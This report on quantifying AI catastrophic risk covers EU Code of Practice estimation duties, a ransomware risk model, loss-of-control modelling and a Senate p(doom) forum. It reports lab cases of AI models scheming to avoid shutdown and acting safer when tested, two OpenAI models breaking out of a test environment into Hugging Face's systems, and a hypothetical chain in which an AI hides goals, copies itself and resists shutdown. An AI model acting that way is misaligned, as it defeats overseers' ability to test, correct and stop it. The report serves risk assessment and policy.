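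The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) describes it as a foundation for a comprehensive report due in 2027. The preliminary report made headlines for warning that nobody can guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as Reuters reported it in Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026).

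This warning fits almost any probability, as does the UK Government Office for Science's 2023 wording, "insufficient evidence to rule out", but the panel has newer evidence. According to eWeek, it documents laboratory cases in which AI systems lied and schemed to avoid being shut down, and others in which models recognised a test and behaved more safely until it was over. These findings should make a reader somewhat more worried about loss of control, but how much more depends on how often such behaviour would occur outside a laboratory and whether people would catch it in time.

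The panel may have to make that judgement itself. In 2024 the advisory body suggested several signs that the world might need an international AI agency with its own powers, including the "prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems". It proposed that the panel commission research on the question. The researchers would then have to say how likely such systems must be before governments act.

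## The EU duty to estimate probability and severity

The European Union requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to assess the danger from them, and it can fine those that don't. The official bodies described so far either assessed the danger from AI themselves or asked experts to do it. The EU's rules come fairly close to the standard Stuart Russell described to the House of Lords committee, under which nuclear operators must show how likely a catastrophic failure is.

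Developers know things about their models that officials don't. They can test a model before release and with its safeguards switched off. Independent experts, GO-Science noted in 2023, generally couldn't examine the models' inner workings. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared these models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle. But a developer loses revenue if it judges its own model too dangerous to sell, so somebody else needs to check that judgement.

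### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Systemic risk is narrower. In the annotated text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, it means a risk that comes specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes products that other companies build on a model.

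Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The duty to consider probability comes from the definitions, since the article itself doesn't mention percentages, estimates or probability. A systemic risk is a kind of risk, and risk includes probability, so a provider that described only the severity of a disaster would not have assessed the risk. Neither the article nor the definitions specify how exact the provider must be about the probability.

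The Act also sets no threshold for a "significant impact", whereas California's Senate Bill 53 and the Lords committee's harm table both give numbers of deaths and sums of money. Under the EU definition, one company could estimate the chance of a cyber attack that costs €1 billion and another the chance of one that costs €100 billion, and both would be assessing a systemic risk. The legal scholar Samuel Carey argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category, and so institutionalises uncertainty instead of resolving it.

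The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations) to train it. The experts who drafted the detailed rules expected them to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

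### Who wrote and signed the Code of Practice

The detailed rules are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Separate groups wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the third deals with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* sets out ten commitments, divided into numbered measures.

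Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, along with six vice-chairs, led the groups that wrote this chapter. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, chose them partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome. A first consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 responses.

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives no probability for loss of control. The Code he helped write requires companies to estimate that risk for their own models, and so assumes that such an estimate is possible. The two positions are compatible, since the report summarises published research while a company can gather evidence about a particular model.

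Companies can choose whether to sign the code. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55, but can show compliance in another way.

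Article 55 lets companies rely on a code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until harmonised European standards exist. Following those standards creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would assume the company complies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) both overstate the effect of signing the Code by attaching this presumption to it. According to Samwald and colleagues, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory could therefore present its estimate in a format the Code permits and still face action if the work behind the estimate was careless.

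### From a list of risks to a model of the harm

A signatory has to complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. It begins by listing the risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and works out which of them are systemic. Four risks are compulsory whatever this exercise finds:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks
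- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The company then writes scenarios for each risk. For cyber offence, it might describe a criminal gang using the model to shut down a hospital network.

Next, it gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, forecasts of general trends and interviews with experts. In the hospital example, it would want to know how often gangs already attack hospitals and how many of those attacks fail for lack of skill.

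It also tests the model itself. The tests must be at least "state-of-the-art" and must include open-ended exploration, because a fixed list of questions can miss an unexpected ability. Samwald and colleagues mention red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

In risk modelling, the company connects these findings to its scenarios. To get from a test score to the number of hospitals that will close, it has to consider who would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and what damage would follow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the steps inform one another, so a weak point in the risk model may call for a new test. The company then uses the results of the modelling to estimate probability and severity.

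A signatory to the Code must estimate a risk even when the evidence is limited, and must explain the estimate's assumptions and uncertainties. For risks that scientists can't yet assess completely, Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and say that companies should extrapolate from current trends when identifying them. Willis and colleagues at RAND, by contrast, gave no probability for an AI catastrophe because the evidence was limited.

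### What counts as an estimate

Under Measure 3.4, "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk." They must use at least state-of-the-art methods and can present the result in any adequate format, such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative".

A purely qualitative estimate is therefore enough. So is a semi-quantitative one, which usually means a scale of numbered or named levels that stand for ranges, like the 1 to 5 scores in the UK's National Risk Register. Samwald and colleagues give three examples:

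| Format | Example in the Code | What it shows about probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" | Nothing separate from severity |
| Qualitative matrix | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" | A word with no range attached |
| Quantitative matrix | "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage" | A range of percentages |

A company has to estimate both probability and severity, but it may combine them in one word, such as "critical". The AI Office can't separate the two estimates from that word alone, because "critical" could describe a 50% chance of a serious accident or a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills millions.

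The second example keeps the two separate but has the same weakness as the 2023 UK papers, because Measure 3.4 doesn't define the range that "unlikely" covers. It also doesn't specify a time period for the probability.

Even the quantitative format can be vague. A 1 to 5% chance of €1 billion to €10 billion in damage implies an expected loss of €10 million to €500 million. But a regulator can at least see how wide that range is and ask the company to explain it.

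The Code allows companies to quantify risk but doesn't oblige them to. Its risk tiers must be measurable, but Measure 3.4 in the final text doesn't require quantitative risk indicators, which come from the draft of March 2025. Some commentary describes the Code as more numerical than it is. For example, *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) says companies must adopt "measurable risk tiers, unacceptable risk thresholds, and quantitative risk indicators".

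Numerical estimates matter most to a regulator who wants to know the total risk. Suppose ten companies each estimate a 1% chance that their model will cause a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The public might not accept that risk even if each company considers its own 1% acceptable. The AI Office receives all the reports and could do this calculation if the companies gave numbers, but not if they only described the risk as "unlikely".

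### How a company decides whether the risk is acceptable

Once it has an estimate, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It does this mainly with risk tiers, which it defines in advance for each risk. The lowest tier for cyber offence might cover a model that helps beginners exploit known weaknesses, and the highest a model that can attack a national power grid unaided. The company must define tiers for the four specified risks, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

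The company must define its tiers by what the model can do, and it may add risk estimates to the definition. It must consider its estimate when it makes the decision and justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, but it doesn't have to specify a maximum probability. Two companies could both estimate a 3% chance of a catastrophic attack, and one could release its model while the other held its model back, without either breaking a numerical limit.

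A practical argument for this arrangement is that testers can measure whether a model completes a simulated attack much more reliably than anyone can estimate how often real attackers would succeed with it. But a company that sets capability tiers still has to judge how probable the harm becomes at each tier, as it would when setting the triggers of an early warning system, and a reader may not notice that judgement.

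The company also has to leave a safety margin that allows for tests that miss some of what a model can do, safeguards that people get around, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

The company reports this to the AI Office in a Model Report before the model goes on sale. The report must contain the risk estimates, the reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. For each relevant test, the company includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can judge some of the evidence for themselves.

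The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a signatory must assign within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assigning them could reduce the conflict of interest if the people who check an estimate don't depend on the product's release. However, outsiders may never see the estimates, because EU law protects the confidentiality of what companies send to the AI Office.

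### The duty to forecast the next risk tier

Under Measure 1.1, signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. They must do this for each systemic risk for which they have defined tiers. For example, a company whose models have reached at most the second tier for cyber offence must estimate when it will have one that exceeds that tier.

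The answer "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". For example, a company might give a 20% chance of passing the tier within six months and 60% within a year. It has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies.

Such a forecast does not measure the probability of harm, because a company may be sure of reaching a tier next year and equally sure that its safeguards will work. But it provides the date missing from Paul Christiano's estimates, at least for the company's own models.

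The AI Office can also compare these forecasts with what later happens, and trust a company less if its past forecasts were wrong. An earlier draft explicitly required companies to validate their forecasts over time, for example against historical trends. The final text requires them to keep the forecasts up to date and to use their best efforts to gather relevant information from models already on the market.

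The AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories in February 2026 to help companies apply the Code consistently. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the Office discussed how information about how models are used and behave in the real world could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information could also improve the forecasts, for instance by showing that users have found abilities the company's tests missed.

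### How the drafts changed

The final text is firmer than the earlier drafts about estimating probability but more relaxed about numbers:

| Version | Estimating the risk | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Identify the "probability of such risks materialising" by each route | When a model will trigger warning indicators |
| December 2024 | Methods "can be quantitative as well as qualitative" | When a model will reach each new risk tier |
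| March 2025 | Give figures "where possible and appropriate" | When a model will have the dangerous abilities behind each tier, in figures where possible |
| July 2025 | Estimate "the probability and severity of harm", in numbers or words | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far |

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) suggested in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies might have to reduce a severe risk or "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood" of its happening. This is close to the standard that Russell described for nuclear power. They also proposed grading the dangers by "tiers of severity", but asked readers whether that name would cause confusion, since the Act defines risk by probability as well as severity.

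The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced these with "risk tiers", which companies could define by expected harm, among other things. Where possible, the tiers were to follow a fixed scale to allow comparisons between companies. The chairs said they wanted to match existing risk management standards without prescribing a process too rigid for AI. The draft also contained numerical targets, such as having forecasts for 100% of the tiers a company had not yet reached.

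The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) expressed the strongest preference for numbers. It said that companies "shall state these estimates in quantitative terms" where possible and appropriate. For the most important risks, companies also had to use their best efforts to track quantitative indicators of progress towards each tier. One sample estimate took the form "an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses".

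In the same draft, the chairs also dropped the common scale because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define their own tiers. They dropped numerical targets as well, and called several of them "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without serving its purpose. For example, a company could have reached 100% on forecasts by filling in worthless guesses.

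The chairs changed the forecasting duty after unnamed stakeholders objected that outcomes, such as widespread economic damage, are harder to predict than capabilities. The objection is reasonable, because damage depends on attackers, defenders and luck as well as the model. It is a good reason to forecast capabilities separately, but outcomes still need to be estimated. Harm is an outcome, and the final Measure 3.4 still requires an estimate of its probability.

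Not every company objected to the estimation measure. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, wrote a response titled *EU AI Act* that praised the March version for its scientific grounding and use of past incidents. It objected to the chairs' choice of risks, calling two of the categories among the "most problematic". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension over that choice between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights.

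The final list leans towards extreme dangers. The first two drafts made it compulsory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination, but this isn't among the four specified risks in the final version. A signatory must therefore always estimate the risk from loss of control, but must estimate the risk from discrimination only if its own review finds that risk to be systemic.

In July 2025 the chairs removed the preference for figures and kept numbers as one option. They gave no specific reason. In their statement on the final text, they mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but didn't connect either to the estimation measure. One possible explanation is that a stricter rule in the Code would have been harder to defend, because the Act requires companies to assess systemic risks but doesn't require numbers. Companies may also have resisted writing down figures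 that a court could later read.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order companies to correct problems and restrict access to a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

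It has few people to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. A year earlier, the chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and a separate team to study trends at the frontier of AI. A small staff will struggle to redo a company's risk model, and will have little to check if the company gives only a one-word estimate.

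The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Mätzler, the AI Office expects companies to have prepared by now, whether they signed the Code or chose another way to comply.

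An incident the month before had shown how much officials depend on companies for evidence. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Under the Code, companies must take serious incidents into account when estimating risk.

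EU lawmakers have since amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus, but none of the changes Gao describes alters the duty to assess systemic risks. According to Gao, the law postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 or August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent.

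## How developers can produce the estimates the EU asks for

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm with state-of-the-art methods, but doesn't define those methods. Researchers have no consensus on what the state of the art is, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts.

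The main way to produce a numerical estimate is quantitative risk modelling. The modeller breaks a harm into a chain of steps, estimates a probability or rate for each one and multiplies them together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first did this on a large scale in 1975, when it split reactor accidents into smaller failures that engineers could estimate one at a time. Nobody has a similar breakdown of the ways AI could cause harm, but a criminal who uses AI still has to complete certain steps, and testers can measure how much an AI model helps with some of them.

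### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year to shut down a large company's network. The attempts succeed 5% of the time, and each success costs $20 million. The expected harm is

50 × 4 × 0.05 × $20 million = $200 million a year

A new AI model then raises the success rate to 8%. The groups succeed 16 times a year instead of 10, and the expected harm rises to $320 million. The extra $120 million is the model's uplift. If safeguards prevent the groups from using the model in half of the attempts, the uplift falls to $60 million.

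The developer doesn't really know any of these inputs, so it should replace each one with a range:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Success rate with the AI model | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Harm per success | $5 million | $20 million | $80 million |

Multiplying all the low values gives $10 million a year, and multiplying all the high values gives $10.2 billion. It would be a strange coincidence if every input were at the same end of its range, so modellers usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the inputs are unrelated, 90% of the results fall between about $50 million and $2 billion. (This assumes lognormal distributions, in which a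 value below half the central one is as likely as a value above double.)

The average of the simulated results is about $600 million, nearly twice the $320 million calculated from the central values, because a few very expensive outcomes raise it. A company that multiplied only its best guesses would therefore understate the expected harm. The range also depends on whether the inputs are related. If a better AI model attracts more groups and makes their attacks more damaging, high values will tend to occur together. In the extreme case where all four inputs rise and fall together, the 90% range runs from $10 million to $10.2 billion.

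The relative increase in expected harm is easier to estimate than the total. Raising the success rate from 5% to 8% increases expected harm by 60% whether there are 25 groups or 100. The relative increase may be enough to choose between two safeguards, but the EU asks for probability and severity, and a 60% increase matters much less if the harm was small to begin with.

The same arithmetic gives a probability for rare disasters. If five groups each attempted a much harder attack once a year, and each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, the expected number of successes would be 0.01 a year, so the chance of at least one such disaster in a year would be about 1%.

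### A published model of a ransomware attack

The most detailed published attempt to do this for AI comes mainly from the research organisation SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyber attacks, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a powerful state. It sets out one in full, a ransomware attack on a firm with 75 to 250 employees. In this scenario, about ten criminals break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal the firm's data, encrypt its files and demand money.

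The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. They first estimated how often each step succeeds without help from AI:

| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
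| Gather the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control of the malware from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if the previous step succeeded. Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. With ten groups, 200 attempts per group and about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery costs per success, the expected harm is about $102 million a year.

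The number of groups is itself calculated from several estimates. Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 criminal partners work with ransomware suppliers and that 200 of them are groups of ten. They then multiplied the 200 by the share that attack firms of this size (40%), the share that both steal and encrypt data (40%) and the share that break in through software flaws (29%). The result is about nine, which they rounded to ten, with a range from one to 40. Some of the shares come from industry surveys and others are guesses.

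The researchers could compare part of the result with real data. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in the model, their total income would be about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, put the real total for 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm the estimates for individual steps, because an overestimate in one could cancel out an underestimate in another.

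### From test scores to probabilities

The next step is to estimate how AI changes these figures. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Benchmark scores don't directly measure how much AI would help real attackers, so the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' estimates, to judge what the scores imply. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried this with one benchmark and one input.

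For the ransomware model, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered tasks at five levels of difficulty. For each level, they assumed an AI model that could solve the task at that level and all the easier ones, then estimated ten inputs to the ransomware model, such as how often criminals using the AI model would get into a network. Each expert had 50 such estimates to make, each with a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers in a session run by superforecasters and revised them.

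This took so much time that the human experts covered only one of the nine attacks. For the other eight, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Claude also made estimates for the ransomware model that the humans had worked on. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply along the chain, and in some cases the humans' answers implied an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as Claude's answers did.

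Human experts are an imperfect standard too. One expert's value for an input was only a third as high with AI as without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. But Jackson and colleagues warn that it is circular for a developer to use its own AI model to judge how dangerous that model is, because a more capable model might recognise what the estimates are for and bias them.

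### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues found that the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing. It lowered the expected harm in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. Claude's written explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the researchers think the decrease is partly an artefact, because Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Such ranges leave out the most expensive outcomes, which lowers the average even if the central guess stays the same.

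The results for ransomware attacks on small firms, based on Claude's estimates, show how wide the ranges become:

| AI available to attackers | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every task used from the two benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

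The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. Comparing the $103 million with the $102 million baseline doesn't show how much difference AI made, because the baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps with most.

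Simplifications also affect the totals. Murray and colleagues assume that criminals can use the AI without any safeguards and that defenders don't improve, which raises the estimates. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers them. Jackson and colleagues note that many current models probably give only a lower bound on the total risk in their field, because nobody can model every scenario. A company can use a lower bound to show that a risk is too high, but not to show that it is acceptably low.

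### What companies disclose

AI companies' published safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. The companies attach safeguards to each threshold and test whether a model has reached it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. These companies don't set thresholds for the risk itself. By comparison, the US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

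In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues similarly found that the thresholds were mostly qualitative or based on capabilities, and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" lacked the numbers needed to enforce them consistently.

Such a framework describes which abilities worry the company and what it will do if it finds them, but not how likely an attack is or how much the safeguards reduce that likelihood. In the invented example, the company might report that its model had crossed the threshold for helping criminals break into networks and that it had added safeguards. It could report this whether the remaining uplift was $60 million a year or $60,000.

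Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case doesn't have to include a probability, although it could use a risk model as evidence. Some researchers have proposed giving each claim in the argument a probability, but a developer would then need to be very sure of each claim to be confident in the whole argument. If the argument depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 60% sure that all ten are true.

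Companies may give more precise estimates in their confidential reports to the EU's AI Office.

### Why loss of control is harder to model

Murray and colleagues could draw on records of cyber crime such as ransom payments, police reports and surveys of victims, and other researchers have analysed more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. No such records exist for loss of control scenarios, which *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* describes as "by definition unprecedented".

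This is a particular problem for methods that start with a baseline, as Murray and colleagues do when they estimate how far AI raises an existing rate of attacks. The rate of losing control of advanced AI was zero before it existed, so multiplying that rate by any uplift still gives zero. They acknowledge the same difficulty with new kinds of cyber attack, for which someone would have to choose the starting figures without any past cases.

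Biological weapons are an intermediate case, since the absence of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the baseline. If a certain kind of attack had a 14% chance each year, the chance of 20 years without one would be only about 5%, so 20 years without one would be good evidence that the yearly chance was lower than 14%. Years without a loss of control are weaker evidence about the future, because past AI systems were less capable than the ones people worry about.

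Researchers also have no agreed list of the steps that lead to loss of control. Jackson and colleagues note that the field has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of cyberattack techniques. An analyst could invent a chain in which an AI system acquires a goal its developers didn't intend, hides it during tests, gains access to outside computers, copies itself there and survives attempts to shut it down. If each of the five steps had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability of one in 100,000.

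But a system that is able and inclined to deceive its testers may well manage the later steps too. If the first step has a 10% chance and each later one has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the result is about 4%, 4,000 times higher. No past case shows which assumption is closer to the truth. Another analyst might use ten steps, or start with people gradually handing decisions over to AI. An estimate that covers only one route will be too low if there are several.

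Cyber risk models have a milder version of this problem. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, yet most risk models treat their inputs as independent. Correcting this takes a lot of work, because a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related.

Since modellers can't check a loss-of-control estimate against outcomes, the workshop participants suggested partial substitutes. A modeller can vary each input to see which ones change the answer most, or build several models on different assumptions and compare them. If two models give very different totals but the same safeguard helps most in both, a company can still act on that result.

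Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but they have tested it mainly on cyber attacks. For now, a developer could use broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Murray and colleagues report that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed such a system in 2025, with likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude. A company might say that the chance of losing control of its model within a year is between one in 10,000 and one in 100. Such a band would rest mostly on judgement, and the company should say so.

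### The missing tests and data

These estimates are hard to produce partly because many of the available tests are limited. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes benchmarks for harmful behaviour as "still under active development". It calls those for cyber attacks "quite mature" but says tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. Of the 144 safety evaluations in a survey it cites, many test only narrow aspects of safety, and many include questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the study, but an outside expert wrote it and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

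Vanschoren also warns that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk. A model with middling scores on general tests may still be good at helping with a cyber attack, so general scores are a poor input for a risk model. To save money, the study recommends the most expensive safety tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses. This could miss the middling models Vanschoren is worried about, unless their developers intend them for high-risk uses.

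*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives a wider list of gaps. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU's AI Office, helped to produce it after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. For biological and chemical weapons, it calls for studies of how much AI helps an attacker and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. The studies would replace some of the experts' guesses with measurements, and companies could compare their estimates with the thresholds.

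For loss of control, the priority is tests that still work when an AI model can detect that it is being tested. If the AI model hid dangerous abilities, a risk model that relied on its test scores would underestimate the probability of loss of control.

Casper and Mindermann also ask for harder cyber tests and shared reporting of serious attacks that involve AI. Both would help with the ransomware model, whose benchmarks can't distinguish between AI models that solve every task. AI's abilities are also growing quickly. Casper and Mindermann write that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

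Better reporting would help fill the gaps in the baseline, since criminals rarely publicise failed attacks and victims often keep quiet about successful ones. Better reporting is also becoming more urgent. Jackson and colleagues warn that as more criminals use AI, it will be harder to find out how often attacks succeed without it, and so to measure how much difference AI makes.

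## Numbers in the US Congress

On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, gave 17 people 30 seconds each to state their odds on the future of humanity. According to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), he wanted a p(doom) and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). By comparison, the experts who worked on Murray and colleagues' ransomware model each made 50 estimates about a single kind of attack.

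Schumer was opening "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", the eighth of nine private "AI Insight Forums" that he and three other senators held that autumn to prepare for legislation. The guests included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, senior scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive of Boston Dynamics, a trade union official, a biosecurity specialist, and investors who thought the fears were overblown.

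### Answers in 30 seconds

The forum was private, so the public knows the answers only from what participants told reporters. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* reports that the answers were "all over the place" and that some people declined to answer. One participant called the exercise "kind of surreal". Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up but would not give his own figure.

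Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. His p(doom) was in double digits, but he told Miller that the exact number mattered little. He said the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) were all "unacceptably high".

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave no number but put the risk somewhere near that of other unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Physicists could check that fear against nature, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. No such check exists for AGI, which weakens the comparison.

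Russell rejected the question. He told Miller the threat was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people are deciding what will happen, not just forecasting it as they do the weather. This is a fair criticism of a p(doom) that doesn't specify what governments do. But a senator deciding whether to license AI developers would still want to know how likely a disaster is with licences and without them, two probabilities that Schumer's question didn't separate.

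Axios explains p(doom) as the probability of AGI being "disastrous for humanity", a definition that doesn't specify how bad the outcome must be or by when it must happen. It is also unclear whether p(hope) covered every outcome except doom. Someone might give doom 20% and hope 50%, and assign the remaining 30% to a mediocre outcome.

Several participants answered zero. Russell told Miller that those who did were almost exactly the people with "a financial interest in the matter". Nobody has published a list of the answers that would let outsiders check his claim. Russell had also campaigned for a pause in AI development. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have a financial interest too, but both companies take catastrophic risk seriously in their written statements. A literal probability of zero means that no evidence could change the speaker's mind, so the participants who said it more likely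 meant that the chance was too small to worry about.

### The one estimate in writing

Participants also submitted written statements, 15 of which appear in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office. The statements by Bengio, Bourgon, Russell, Omaar and the two AI companies' scientists contain no probability of extinction. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund and sees no plausible path from AI to human extinction, gave one.

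Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, recommends multiplying the probabilities of the steps to a catastrophe, as Murray and colleagues later did for ransomware. The example covers an AI takeover that kills everyone within 100 years. The last column below uses invented figures to show how much depends on the later steps:

| Step | Ng's estimate | If the later steps are easier |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 0.1% | 0.1% |
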